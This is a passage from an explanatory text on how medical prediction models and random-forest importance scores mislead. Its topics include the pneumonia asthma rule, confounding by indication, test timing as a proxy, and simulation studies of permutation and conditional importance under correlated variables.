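In the intensive-care records, the breathing tube made patients with good oxygen levels look sicker than a clinician would expect. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. In the best-known case, which Gennatas and colleagues cite, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The case comes from a 1990s American project that tried to identify which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home.

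### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals. Each patient's record had 46 variables, including asthma, and about 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. None of the eight was a random forest, which did not yet exist.

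One of the eight was a program that searches for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a second program chose among these rules. The second program weighted the mistake of calling a patient who later died "low risk" up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the low-risk group to die. With a weight of 30, the rules met this target on the test patients and placed 35% of them in the low-risk group.

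Neither paper includes the asthma rule. It became widely known through Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks and described it in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The rule learner had produced, from one of the project's datasets, the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked its doctors, who consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

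The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but nobody could interpret them. The team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and feared they had learned similar patterns that nobody would find. For use with real patients, the team preferred logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds the results. This model also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

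Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the data from the 14,199 patients using the readable tree ensemble, built from risk curves, that Chen and colleagues went on to use for MIMIC-II. Caruana and colleagues also included ten terms for pairs of variables. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not noticed the last two effects, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains them too.

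The asthma effect appears only as a graph, without a number, but the graph's scale gives a rough limit on its size. All the graphs share a vertical axis, measured in log odds, whose lower end is −0.4. Unless the graph cuts the effect off, asthma multiplied the odds of death by no less than e^(−0.4), or 0.67. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, that lowers the risk to no less than 7.6%.

The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it rests on their judgement. The 46 variables do not include admission to intensive care, so the model could not show that intensive care was why fewer asthma patients died. The database also covered only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors are quicker to admit people with asthma, even with milder pneumonia, the asthma patients in the records would be less ill on average, and fewer would die even if the extra treatment did nothing. Neither explanation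 gives any reason to think that asthma makes pneumonia safer to treat at home.

### Accuracy rewards the pattern

As with the oxygen ratio, a test on unseen patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because a model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk predicted deaths in those hospitals better than one that did not. Any method that reduces error will therefore tend to learn the pattern, and a method flexible enough to find weaker or more complicated patterns will learn more patterns of this kind. The rule learner found the pattern for asthma but missed the one for chest pain. Caruana believes that the neural networks had found both, though nobody could check.

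The models differed little in accuracy on these patients, with AUCs of 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.858 for the risk curves with pairwise interactions. Caruana and colleagues did not publish an importance ranking for the forest, so asthma's rank is unknown. A ranking would probably not have alarmed anyone, because importance scores do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

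For a split on a yes-or-no variable, the fall in Gini impurity can be written as

2 × *q* × (1 − *q*) × *d*²

where *q* is the share of patients with the condition and *d* is the difference between the death rates of those with it and those without. (For smoking among the eight patients who left hospital, *q* was 5/8 and *d* was 0.6, which gives the same 0.169 as before.) Because the formula squares the difference, a condition that lowers the death rate by five points gets the same score as one that raises it by five points. Permutation importance has the same blind spot, and so does a ranking by average absolute Shapley scores.

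The formula also contains *q*, so a condition that few patients have gets a low score even when it greatly affects their risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest ordering terms by a mixture of measures, such as the drop in AUC when a term is removed and the largest change it makes to any patient's risk. The second measure would raise the rank of a rare condition that the others place near the bottom.

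### How good treatment removes a danger from the data

Suppose a condition raises the risk of death from 10% to 20% without intensive treatment. Ten percent of patients have the condition, and all of them receive that treatment. The records contain the condition and the outcome, but not the treatment. The link a model finds between the condition and death then depends on how well the treatment works.

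| Deaths prevented by the treatment | Death rate with the condition | Death rate without it | Fall in impurity from a split on the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 0.0018 |
| A quarter | 15% | 10% | 0.00045 |
| Half | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Seven in ten | 6% | 10% | 0.00029 |

The condition is equally dangerous in every row. As treatment improves, the condition's importance score falls to zero, then rises again as its association with the outcome reverses. A low score may therefore mean that a condition is harmless, or that hospitals treat it just well enough to cancel the danger. If the doctors were right, the asthma patients belong in the last row.

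The treatment is a mediator. A model that omits it as a variable estimates the risk that comes with the condition in a hospital that responds to it as this one did. That estimate is meaningful, but someone deciding whether to provide the treatment needs to know the risk without it.

### Drugs at the top of a ranking of deaths

When the treatment itself is one of the variables, the error is usually the opposite. A treatment for the most severely ill, such as the breathing tube, looks harmful if it removes only part of their extra risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the indication is the medical reason for the treatment.

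Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool*, studied 6,051 patients aged 65 or over who had low blood oxygen in intensive care after non-cardiac surgery. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the databases that Gennatas and colleagues used, and 30.4% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers used a statistical penalty of the kind used in RuleFit to reduce 57 variables to 25, then compared six kinds of model. A gradient-boosted tree ensemble performed best, with an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.779 for a random forest.

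Vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise dangerously low blood pressure, were the most important variables by average Shapley score, followed by age and the oxygen ratio. Zhou and colleagues reject a causal reading of this ranking because of confounding by indication, meaning that the drugs may simply mark the most severely ill patients. A causal reading would imply that doctors should withhold norepinephrine from patients in shock.

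Their list of variables makes this very likely. The 25 that remained include five drugs that support the circulation but no blood pressure measurement, only a diagnosis of hypertension (chronically high pressure). Without blood pressure, a model can still detect shock from the drugs that doctors prescribe for it. Adding blood pressure would probably reduce the drugs' importance but not eliminate it, because a patient on norepinephrine may have a normal reading as a result of the drug.

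### Jumps where treatment begins

Many treatments start when a measurement passes a fixed value, which can cause a sudden change in recorded death rates at that value even when the untreated risk changes smoothly. Suppose the untreated risk of death rises steadily with a blood measurement, from 9% at a value of 90 to 10% at 100 and 20% at 200, and doctors give everyone with a value of 100 or more a drug that halves the risk. In the records, 9.9% of patients with a value of 99 die, but only 5% of those with a value of 100. The death rate then climbs again, reaching 10% only at a value of 200. Patients at 120 therefore look safer than patients at 90, although their disease is worse.

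A tree ensemble can follow this curve closely, while a straight-line model would smooth out the step. Every split near 100 improves the predictions and adds to the variable's importance, so part of the score comes from the hospital's treatment rule. In a hospital that starts the drug at 130, a model trained at the first hospital would predict too low a risk for everyone between 100 and 130.

In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the curve for age looks flat until 50 and then climbs, with small jumps at about 67 and 86. They suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and the changes in activity and health insurance that come with it. They think the second may occur because doctors, knowingly or not, treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an accident of the sample, since the estimates are less certain at that age. They propose repeating the analysis on other patients.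 A smoother version of the model shows neither jump. They assume that ordinary boosted trees contain similar jumps, which people miss because they can't see the curves.

Such a step can be more useful than the importance score it inflates. Patients just below a treatment threshold differ very little from those just above it, so if nothing else changes at the threshold, the size of the step estimates the treatment's effect.

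### The hour of a blood test

The records reflect doctors' decisions even when no treatment follows. Ordering a test is a sign of concern, as the missing oxygen ratios showed. Most patients in the pneumonia data had no recorded blood urea value, either because nobody had measured it or because it was assumed to be normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues predicted a lower risk for these patients.

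Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how such decisions relate to survival. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in one year, excluding those over 89 or with no recorded age or sex. They checked whether each patient was recorded as alive three years after the end of that year. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having a test ordered, whatever the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included tests common at routine check-ups.

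The researchers then compared two small models for each test. One used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other used only the timing of the order, meaning its hour, its day of the week and the time since any earlier test of the same type. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests, or 68%.

One detailed example is the white blood cell count, which rises in infections and can fall in bone marrow disease. Overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But patients with normal counts measured at unusual times survived at about the same rate as, or a lower rate than, patients with abnormal counts measured at ordinary times.

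| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived if low | Survived if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order blood tests at four in the morning for people who seem well. Many patients tested at that hour were already in hospital, and adjusting for this explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival. The hour is a proxy for the patient's condition, so moving the test to the afternoon would not help the patient.

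Agniel and colleagues compared one test at a time in deliberately simple models. In a model with hundreds of variables, other variables could carry much of the same information about the illness as the timing does. The study therefore shows how strong the timing signal is, but not how high the hour of a test would rank in a particular forest.

The same signal affects which patients get into a study. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and graded their health on the scale anaesthetists use. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. Selecting only patients with complete records therefore favours sicker ones. Zhou and colleagues excluded patients without an oxygen ratio and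 those with more than 30% of any key measurement missing, so their sample may also over-represent sicker patients.

### When prediction is enough

A modeller can reply that none of this is a fault, because a predictive model is meant to predict, and the hour of a blood test or a prescription for norepinephrine is a fact about the patient like any other. Agniel and colleagues partly agree. They object to treating the effects of medical routine as noise, because these effects can improve predictions if the modeller represents them explicitly.

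The reply holds as long as nobody uses the prediction to change the care that produced the data. Caruana's example is an insurer that wants to set prices and set aside money for future treatment. People with asthma died less often under the existing care, so an insurer that ignored this would make worse forecasts. The same is true of planning beds for next month, provided the hospital's practices don't change.

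The model fails when its predictions decide who gets the treatment. The pneumonia project aimed to send low-risk patients home, but its data came only from patients in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that this required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The assumption fails for people with asthma, whom the model rated low-risk, because their low risk depended on treatment they would lose if sent home.

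The project's researchers knew that the assumption needed testing. Assigning patients at random to home or hospital would be unethical, so Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the predictions and compare patient outcomes between the two groups of doctors. They also turned to a second dataset that included people treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes models trained on 1,601 patients from this dataset and tested on 686. The best neural network would have sent 394 of the test patients home, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome.

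But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been in hospital, and the comparison assumes that they would have done equally well at home. Three more bad outcomes among them would have raised the network's rate to 2.0%, above the doctors' rate. The assumption does have some support. The same paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. However, the clinicians in that trial still made the decisions, so they could admit someone with asthma whatever the model predicted.

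The 2005 study also changed the outcome to count death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Patients saved by intensive care were therefore no longer recorded as having done well. But admission is partly a doctor's decision, so a unit that admits people more readily would record more bad outcomes among equally ill patients. Of the 79 bad outcomes among the test patients, 27 were admissions to intensive care with neither death nor a severe complication.

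A model can also predict accurately without telling doctors anything new. *Behind the paper*, a post about a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the example of troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. A model can predict heart attacks well from the order alone, but the doctor who ordered the test already suspected one. The researchers trained models on billing records from nearly 43 million hospital stays, which listed what staff had done and used but contained no test results. With an average of 120 variables per patient, these models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to that of published models that used an average of 217,000 variables from full medical records. The researchers propose that anyone who builds a model for individual patients should first measure how well doctors' actions alone predict the outcome. Any improvement from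 the full model might then reflect information the doctors didn't already have.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes a check of this kind, measuring how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. Such a check matters more once a model is in use, because the model's predictions can alter its later inputs. If a low predicted risk leads a doctor to skip a test, the missing test may lower the next prediction further.

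Caruana warns against deleting the suspect variable. In the pneumonia data, a model without asthma would still have had wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of each patient's diseases that included asthma. It could have recovered part of the pattern from these, in a form that is harder to see. He recommends keeping the variable in a model whose curves people can read, and then correcting the curve. However, the size of the correction could not be estimated from the records, because every patient with asthma and pneumonia in them had been admitted to hospital.

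## How a variable with no effect earns a high score in simulated data

In hospital records, nobody knows the true effect of asthma or of a breathing tube, so researchers can only check a doubtful importance ranking against medical judgement. With simulated data, the researcher knows the true effects because she writes the equation that generates the outcomes. She then trains a forest on thousands of simulated cases and compares its importance ranking with the equation.

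### The scores from an ideal model

Part of the answer needs only algebra. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out what permutation importance would be if a model had learned the relation between variables and outcome perfectly. In their main case, the variables and the outcome follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of the variables. Each weight is a coefficient, the amount by which the prediction changes when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If accuracy means average squared error, the permutation importance of a variable X with coefficient *a* is

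2 × *a*² × Var(X)

where Var(X) is the variance of X. The 2 comes from the shuffling. Each case receives the value of some other case, and the squared difference between two values drawn at random from the same distribution averages twice the variance. Multiplying by *a*² turns this difference in X into a difference in the prediction.

The other variables do not appear in the formula, but they influence *a*. Suppose there are *p* variables with variance 1, every pair has the same correlation *c*, and each variable has the same covariance *t* with the outcome. (Correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two variables move together. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) Each coefficient is then *t*/(1 + (*p* − 1)*c*), and each variable's importance is

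2 × (*t* / (1 + (*p* − 1)*c*))²

With *t* = 0.9, the scores are as follows.

| Number of variables | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Taken alone, every variable in the table predicts the outcome equally well. The scores fall because related variables carry much of the same information. The ideal model spreads its weight over all of them, so when one is shuffled, the others make up for most of the loss. The ranking can therefore be badly wrong. A sixth variable, unrelated to the others and with a covariance of only 0.2 with the outcome, would score 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, level with each of five related variables whose covariance is 0.9.

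Gregorutti and colleagues grew forests of 1,000 trees on simulated data with *t* = 0.7. The average scores stayed close to the formula's predictions as the correlation between two variables rose from 0 to 1. They also stayed close when the correlation was 0.5 and the number of variables rose from 2 to 62, which lowers the predicted score from 0.44 to 0.001. This evidence comes only from simulation. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had proved that a forest's scores must approach these values when variables are related.

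Their remedy is to delete the lowest-ranked variable, train a new forest, rank again and repeat. In one simulation, two variables had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome. Four other variables, uncorrelated with the rest, had a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The first forest ranked the correlated pair below the other four, even though the pair were the most informative variables. After one of the pair was deleted, the other rose to first place. The formula gives the same reversal: the remaining variable's score rises from 0.27 to 0.98, while each of the four scores 0.72.

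A negative correlation between two variables has the opposite effect and raises their scores. A boiler and the sun both warm a house, but the boiler runs mostly when the sun is not shining, so the temperature hardly changes and neither seems to matter much. Shuffling the boiler's record makes it appear to be on during sunny afternoons and off on freezing nights, and the predictions go badly wrong. For two variables with a correlation of −0.9, the formula gives scores 100 times as high as for two uncorrelated variables with the same covariance with the outcome.

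### A proxy that outscores the cause behind it

The same algebra can give a proxy a higher importance score than the cause it stands for. Suppose lung damage depends on how much a person actually smokes, T, which has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1. Nobody can record T exactly. People misremember, so a questionnaire records T with a random error of variance 1, and the answers have a variance of 2. A blood test measures cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, which follows T with a random error of variance 0.25, so the results have a variance of 1.25. Assume cotinine itself does no harm.

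The best prediction is *a* × (answer) + *b* × (cotinine), with weights that leave an error unrelated to either measurement. This requires

2*a* + *b* = 1

*a* + 1.25*b* = 1

The left-hand sides contain the variances of the two measurements and their covariance, which is 1 because they share only T. The right-hand sides are each measurement's covariance with lung damage, which is also 1. The solution is *a* = 1/6 and *b* = 4/6. The importance of the questionnaire is 2 × (1/6)² × 2 = 0.11, and that of cotinine is 2 × (4/6)² × 1.25 = 1.11.

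Cotinine, which is harmless, scores ten times as high as the record of smoking. The ranking is correct as a measure of prediction, because cotinine is the better guide to how much someone smokes, and more data would not change it. But anyone who read the ranking as a list of causes would conclude that a drug that clears cotinine from the blood would protect the lungs better than quitting smoking.

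The gap depends on how accurate the questionnaire is. In the next table, the harm from smoking and the accuracy of the blood test are the same in every row.

| Error variance of the questionnaire | Importance of the questionnaire | Importance of cotinine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.45 |

When the cause is measured perfectly, the proxy gets no importance. As the measurement gets less accurate, importance shifts to the proxy. A variable's rank therefore depends partly on how accurately it was measured, which gives a precise laboratory value an advantage over a patient's recollection.

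### Too low in some studies, too high in others

Gregorutti and colleagues reviewed earlier simulations and found no agreement on how correlation affects importance scores. Some researchers had found that correlated variables score too low, and others that they score too high. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers held different things constant.

In the table of falling scores, the covariance with the outcome stays at 0.9 while the correlation among the variables rises. More of each variable's covariance then comes from the other variables, so its own coefficient has to shrink. Other researchers keep the coefficients constant and ask whether a variable with the same effect gets the same score when it is correlated with others. In an ideal model it does, because the score, 2 × *a*² × Var(X), depends only on the variable's own coefficient and variance. In a fitted forest,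 the correlated variable often scores higher.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) showed in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that a variable with no effect can earn a high importance score. They simulated outcomes from 12 normally distributed variables, each with variance 1, plus a little noise.

| Variables | Coefficients | Relation to the other variables |
|---|---|---|
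| 1 to 4 | 5, 5, 2, 0 | Correlation of 0.9 with one another |
| 5 to 8 | −5, −5, −2, 0 | None |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | None |

A fair score would be the same for variables 1 and 5, whose effects are equally strong, and zero for variable 4, which has no effect. But the first four variables rise and fall together, so a case with a high value of variable 4 usually has high values of variables 1, 2 and 3, which do affect the outcome. In this design, variable 4 has a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, almost the same as variable 1 (0.82), while variable 5 has a correlation of only −0.36.

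A tree's first split compares variables one at a time, without holding the others constant, so variable 4 looks like an excellent choice. Strobl and colleagues counted how often forests split on each variable. When the algorithm could choose among several variables at the first split, it used variables 3 and 4 less often than 1 and 2 but more often than 5 and 6. Lower in the tree, most of this advantage over 5 and 6 disappeared, because a tree that has already split on variable 1 gains little by splitting on variable 4. Some of it remained, because a branch adjusts only for the variables it has already used.

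Across 500 simulated data sets, permutation importance greatly overestimated the importance of the related variables. The error was largest when the algorithm tried few variables at each split, because variables 3 and 4 were then often tried without a stronger related variable.

Strobl and colleagues add a second cause, the shuffling itself. Shuffling variable 4 breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also breaks its link with variables 1 to 3. Either break can lower accuracy, but only the first is relevant to whether the variable helps to predict the outcome.

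### Predictions for impossible cases

Shuffling a variable also breaks its link to the other predictors, and so produces cases unlike any in the training data. In a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives this example. Hooker and Mentch expanded the paper with Siyu Zhou into a 2021 journal article.

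They demonstrated the mechanism with two variables that both ran from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first variable plus a little noise, and the second had no effect. Because of the correlation, the 200 training cases lay along a diagonal band, and none combined a high value of one variable with a low value of the other. A random forest's predictions changed only with the first variable inside the band, but with both variables outside it.

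Suppose a case has a value of 0.1 for both variables, and shuffling raises the second to 0.9. Trees that split on the first variable still predict about 0.1, but those that split on the second, which worked nearly as well in training, now predict about 0.9. If three trees in ten split on the second variable, the forest's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The error grows, so the second variable earns a score even though it has no effect.

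The main simulation had ten variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The simulation varied the correlation between two of the variables with a coefficient of 1. When these two were uncorrelated, a random forest, a neural network and a linear model all ranked the ten variables correctly, on average over 50 data sets of 2,000 cases. When their correlation was 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the pair above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the variable with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct because the true relationship was linear everywhere, including in regions without data.

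Hooker and Mentch lowered the pair's coefficient to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases. In small samples, even a mild correlation made the pair rank above variables with a coefficient of 1. In large samples, this error persisted only when the correlation was strong.

Impossible cases do not fully explain why both members of the pair gain importance, since each has a real effect. Hooker and Mentch suggest a further reason. A forest flattens the ends of every relation because a final group at the edge averages extreme cases with less extreme ones. Two variables that move together have a strong joint effect, so the trees split on them more often and flatten their effects less than the effect of an unrelated variable with the same coefficient.

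Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, repeated the ten-variable design with 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting. In their second scenario, one variable in the correlated pair had no effect. Once the correlation reached 0.5, the forest's permutation ranking placed this variable too high and its partner, the real cause, slightly too low. They also tested a score based on knockoffs, which replaces a variable with an artificial copy instead of shuffling it. That score ranked the variable with no effect correctly but ranked the real cause too low at correlations of 0.5 and above.

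Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, measured the error in the same design. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the formula for an ideal model gives each variable with a coefficient of 1 a score of 2/12, or 0.167. When the pair had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model and the neural network still scored both variables close to 0.167, while the forest scored them higher. The forest was also the least accurate, explaining 85% of the variation in the outcome compared with about 99% for the other two models.

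Importance scores can be more distorted for other models than for forests. A tree predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, even for unusual cases. A linear model has no such limit. Borgonovo and colleagues trained one with interaction terms on a well-known set of Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars. For one home with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the Shapley importance of the property-tax rate was 448. Shapley importance mixes values from different cases, and some of the mixtures made the model predict prices around −1,000. On the same data, these distortions affected the forest's permutation scores much less.

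### Shuffling among similar cases

One fix is to shuffle a variable only among cases that are similar in other ways. Strobl and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of surgery, which found that hospitals with more complications also had more deaths. The correlation disappeared when the researchers compared only patients whose illnesses were similarly severe, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. Conditional permutation importance, the method Strobl and colleagues propose, makes this kind of comparison inside a forest.

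1. For the variable under test, choose the related variables to hold roughly constant. In the simulation, these were all the variables whose correlation with it was at least 0.2.
2. Measure the accuracy of one tree on its out-of-bag cases.
3. Collect every cutpoint at which that tree splits one of the chosen variables, and extend each cut across the whole data set. Together the cuts form a grid of cells.
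4. Shuffle the variable under test among the cases within each cell, and measure the tree's accuracy again.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first, and average the difference over all the trees.

For the schoolchildren whose shoe size predicts reading ability, a tree might split age at 7, 9 and 11. The procedure would then exchange shoe sizes only within each age group, for example among children aged 7 to 9, so a seven-year-old could no longer receive a teenager's shoe size. Shoe size would lose most of its importance but probably keep a little, because a child of nearly nine has bigger feet and reads better than one who has just turned seven.

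The results in the 12-variable simulation were similar. Variables 3 and 4 lost much of their importance, and variables 1 and 2 scored about the same as 5 and 6. The related variables with small or zero coefficients still scored somewhat higher than their unrelated counterparts. Strobl and colleagues think this may be because the trees still split on them more often and nearer the top.

The close match between variables 1 and 5 may be partly due to the coarse grid, and so less of a success than it looks. Once variables 2, 3 and 4 are known exactly, only 13% of the variance of variable 1 remains to shuffle, so a strict conditional score from an ideal model would be 13% of the score of variable 5.

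A duplicated cause takes this to its limit. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the formula for a linear model in which two variables have a correlation of *c*. On the scale used here, the conditional score of a variable with variance 1 is

2 × *a*² × (1 − *c*²)

With a coefficient of 1, a variable's conditional score is 2 if it is uncorrelated with the other variable, 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. If a hospital records each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, shuffling one column among patients who have the same value in the other changes nothing. Both scores are then zero, even if weight is the strongest cause in the data. Removing one column and training a new model gives the same result, because the remaining column contains the same information. A conditional score near zero means that a variable adds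 little or nothing to the others, which is true of a useless variable and also of a cause recorded twice.

Hooker and Mentch recommend testing related variables together. For two variables with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shuffling both values as a pair gives a joint score of 2 × Var(X₁ + X₂) = 7.6, compared with 0.38 for each one separately. Joint testing requires knowing which variables belong together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of variables.

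Conditional importance does not help with cotinine either, because the questionnaire is a poor record of smoking, and smoking varies among people who gave the same answer. Cotinine still scores 0.67 when the questionnaire answer is held constant, and the questionnaire scores 0.07 when cotinine is held constant, so the proxy keeps its tenfold lead.

Shapley importance involves the same choice. The common version, used on the Boston house prices, creates impossible cases. A conditional version substitutes only values that fit the known ones, but Zhu and Apley show that it can credit a variable the model does not use. In their example, the model uses only one of two related variables. When the correlation is 0.9, the average squared Shapley score is 0.39 for the used variable and 0.20 for the unused one. The two scores become equal as the correlation approaches 1.

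Apley and Zhu's alternative adds up the changes in a model's prediction over many small steps in one variable, taking each step only where real cases exist. It avoids most impossible cases and does not lower the scores of related variables. But like the other scores, it describes the fitted model, and Apley and Zhu warn against reading it as a causal effect.

### A warning test and a correction

Conditional permutation is slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025) report that it works well with up to about 500 cases but becomes impractical as the data grow. They propose TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation), which needs less computation and shows when the ordinary permutation scores are unreliable.

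The test measures how far the shuffling pushes cases from the training data. Before training, the user adds a column of random numbers. For each shuffled case, the test finds the training cases that share its final group in every tree and calculates the average distance to them. It repeats this after shuffling the random column, which cannot produce impossible cases because it is unrelated to everything else. If shuffling a variable gives clearly greater distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is predicting for cases unlike those it learned from. To judge whether the difference is more than chance, the test randomly swaps the two distances within each case, many times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions that give a result as extreme as the real one.

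In a simulation with 500 cases and eight variables, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the related pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value for each unrelated variable was well above 0.5. The test also detected the relationship between two variables that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would have missed the relationship.

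A third simulation shows why the warning matters. Six of the eight variables formed two groups of three, again with a correlation of 0.75, and the other two were unrelated to anything. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two unrelated variables last, but conditional importance ranked them first. The test flagged all six correlated variables. For a group with a correlation of only 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, but the scores were only slightly too high.

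The test fails when there are many variables, because all cases then lie about equally far apart. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 variables, the p-values of related variables rose until they no longer stood out. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the variables into a few weighted sums, each dominated by a limited number of variables. They tried this with seven sums on the activity of 630 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Three of the seven still showed signs of a problem, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test cases.

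Even where it works, the test does not distinguish a proxy from the cause it is correlated with. It flags both, because shuffling either one produces impossible combinations of values. If the cause was not recorded, its proxy may be unrelated to every recorded variable, and in that case the test would not flag the proxy's high score.

*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which related variables hide one another's importance. To score a variable, the method finds the variables related to it among cases with the same outcome and removes them. It then trains one forest with the variable and one without it, and the difference in accuracy is the new score. A second version sorts the variables into separate groups beforehand and removes the other variables in the scored variable's group.

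In one of their examples, a forest distinguishes three types of wheat by seven measurements of the kernels. Compactness is calculated from area and perimeter, so it adds almost nothing once the forest has both, and its ordinary score was close to zero. The first version of the correction raised this score slightly, which the researchers consider reasonable because compactness helps to distinguish the types when used alone. In data on heart patients, the correction greatly raised the scores of age and sex, which had also been close to zero.

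All their tests use real data in which the variables' true effects are unknown, and they judge a correction by whether it agrees with general knowledge, such as that age matters for the heart. This favours any method that raises the scores of variables already believed to matter. The two versions also sometimes disagree. For the groove length of wheat kernels, the first raised the score substantially and the second left it unchanged, because the grouping had separated groove length from area and perimeter.

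The researchers acknowledge that their method slightly overestimates importance, because the removed variables also carry information. They expect the error to be negligible if the remaining variables still predict reasonably well. But the error can be very large for a variable with no effect. In the 12-variable design of Strobl and colleagues, the method would remove variables 1 to 3 before scoring variable 4, which has no effect. Variable 4 would then act as a proxy for all three, and adding it would explain about 62% of the variance of the outcome. Variable 5, which has a coefficient of −5, would explain about 13%.

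## Lung function and height at the top of a stroke ranking

In simulated data, permutation importance overrated correlated variables. Wallace, Mentch and colleagues looked for the same problem in real patients in *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine* (2023). In their forest for predicting strokes, two measures of lung function ranked highest on the default permutation score. Lung function no longer ranked near the top when they used a stricter score, which requires growing a second forest.

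### 124 strokes among 4,512 people

The data came from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recruited people aged 40 or over from nine earlier American studies of heart disease. Each participant had their sleep, breathing and heart rate recorded at home for one night. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether these expensive recordings improve the prediction of stroke when a doctor already has the usual facts, such as age, blood pressure and smoking.

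The analysis covered 4,512 people with no earlier stroke, of whom 124 (2.7%) had a stroke within five years. From 641 recorded variables, the researchers chose 157, including 15 from the overnight recordings. Most pairs of variables were nearly unrelated, but 44 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.7.

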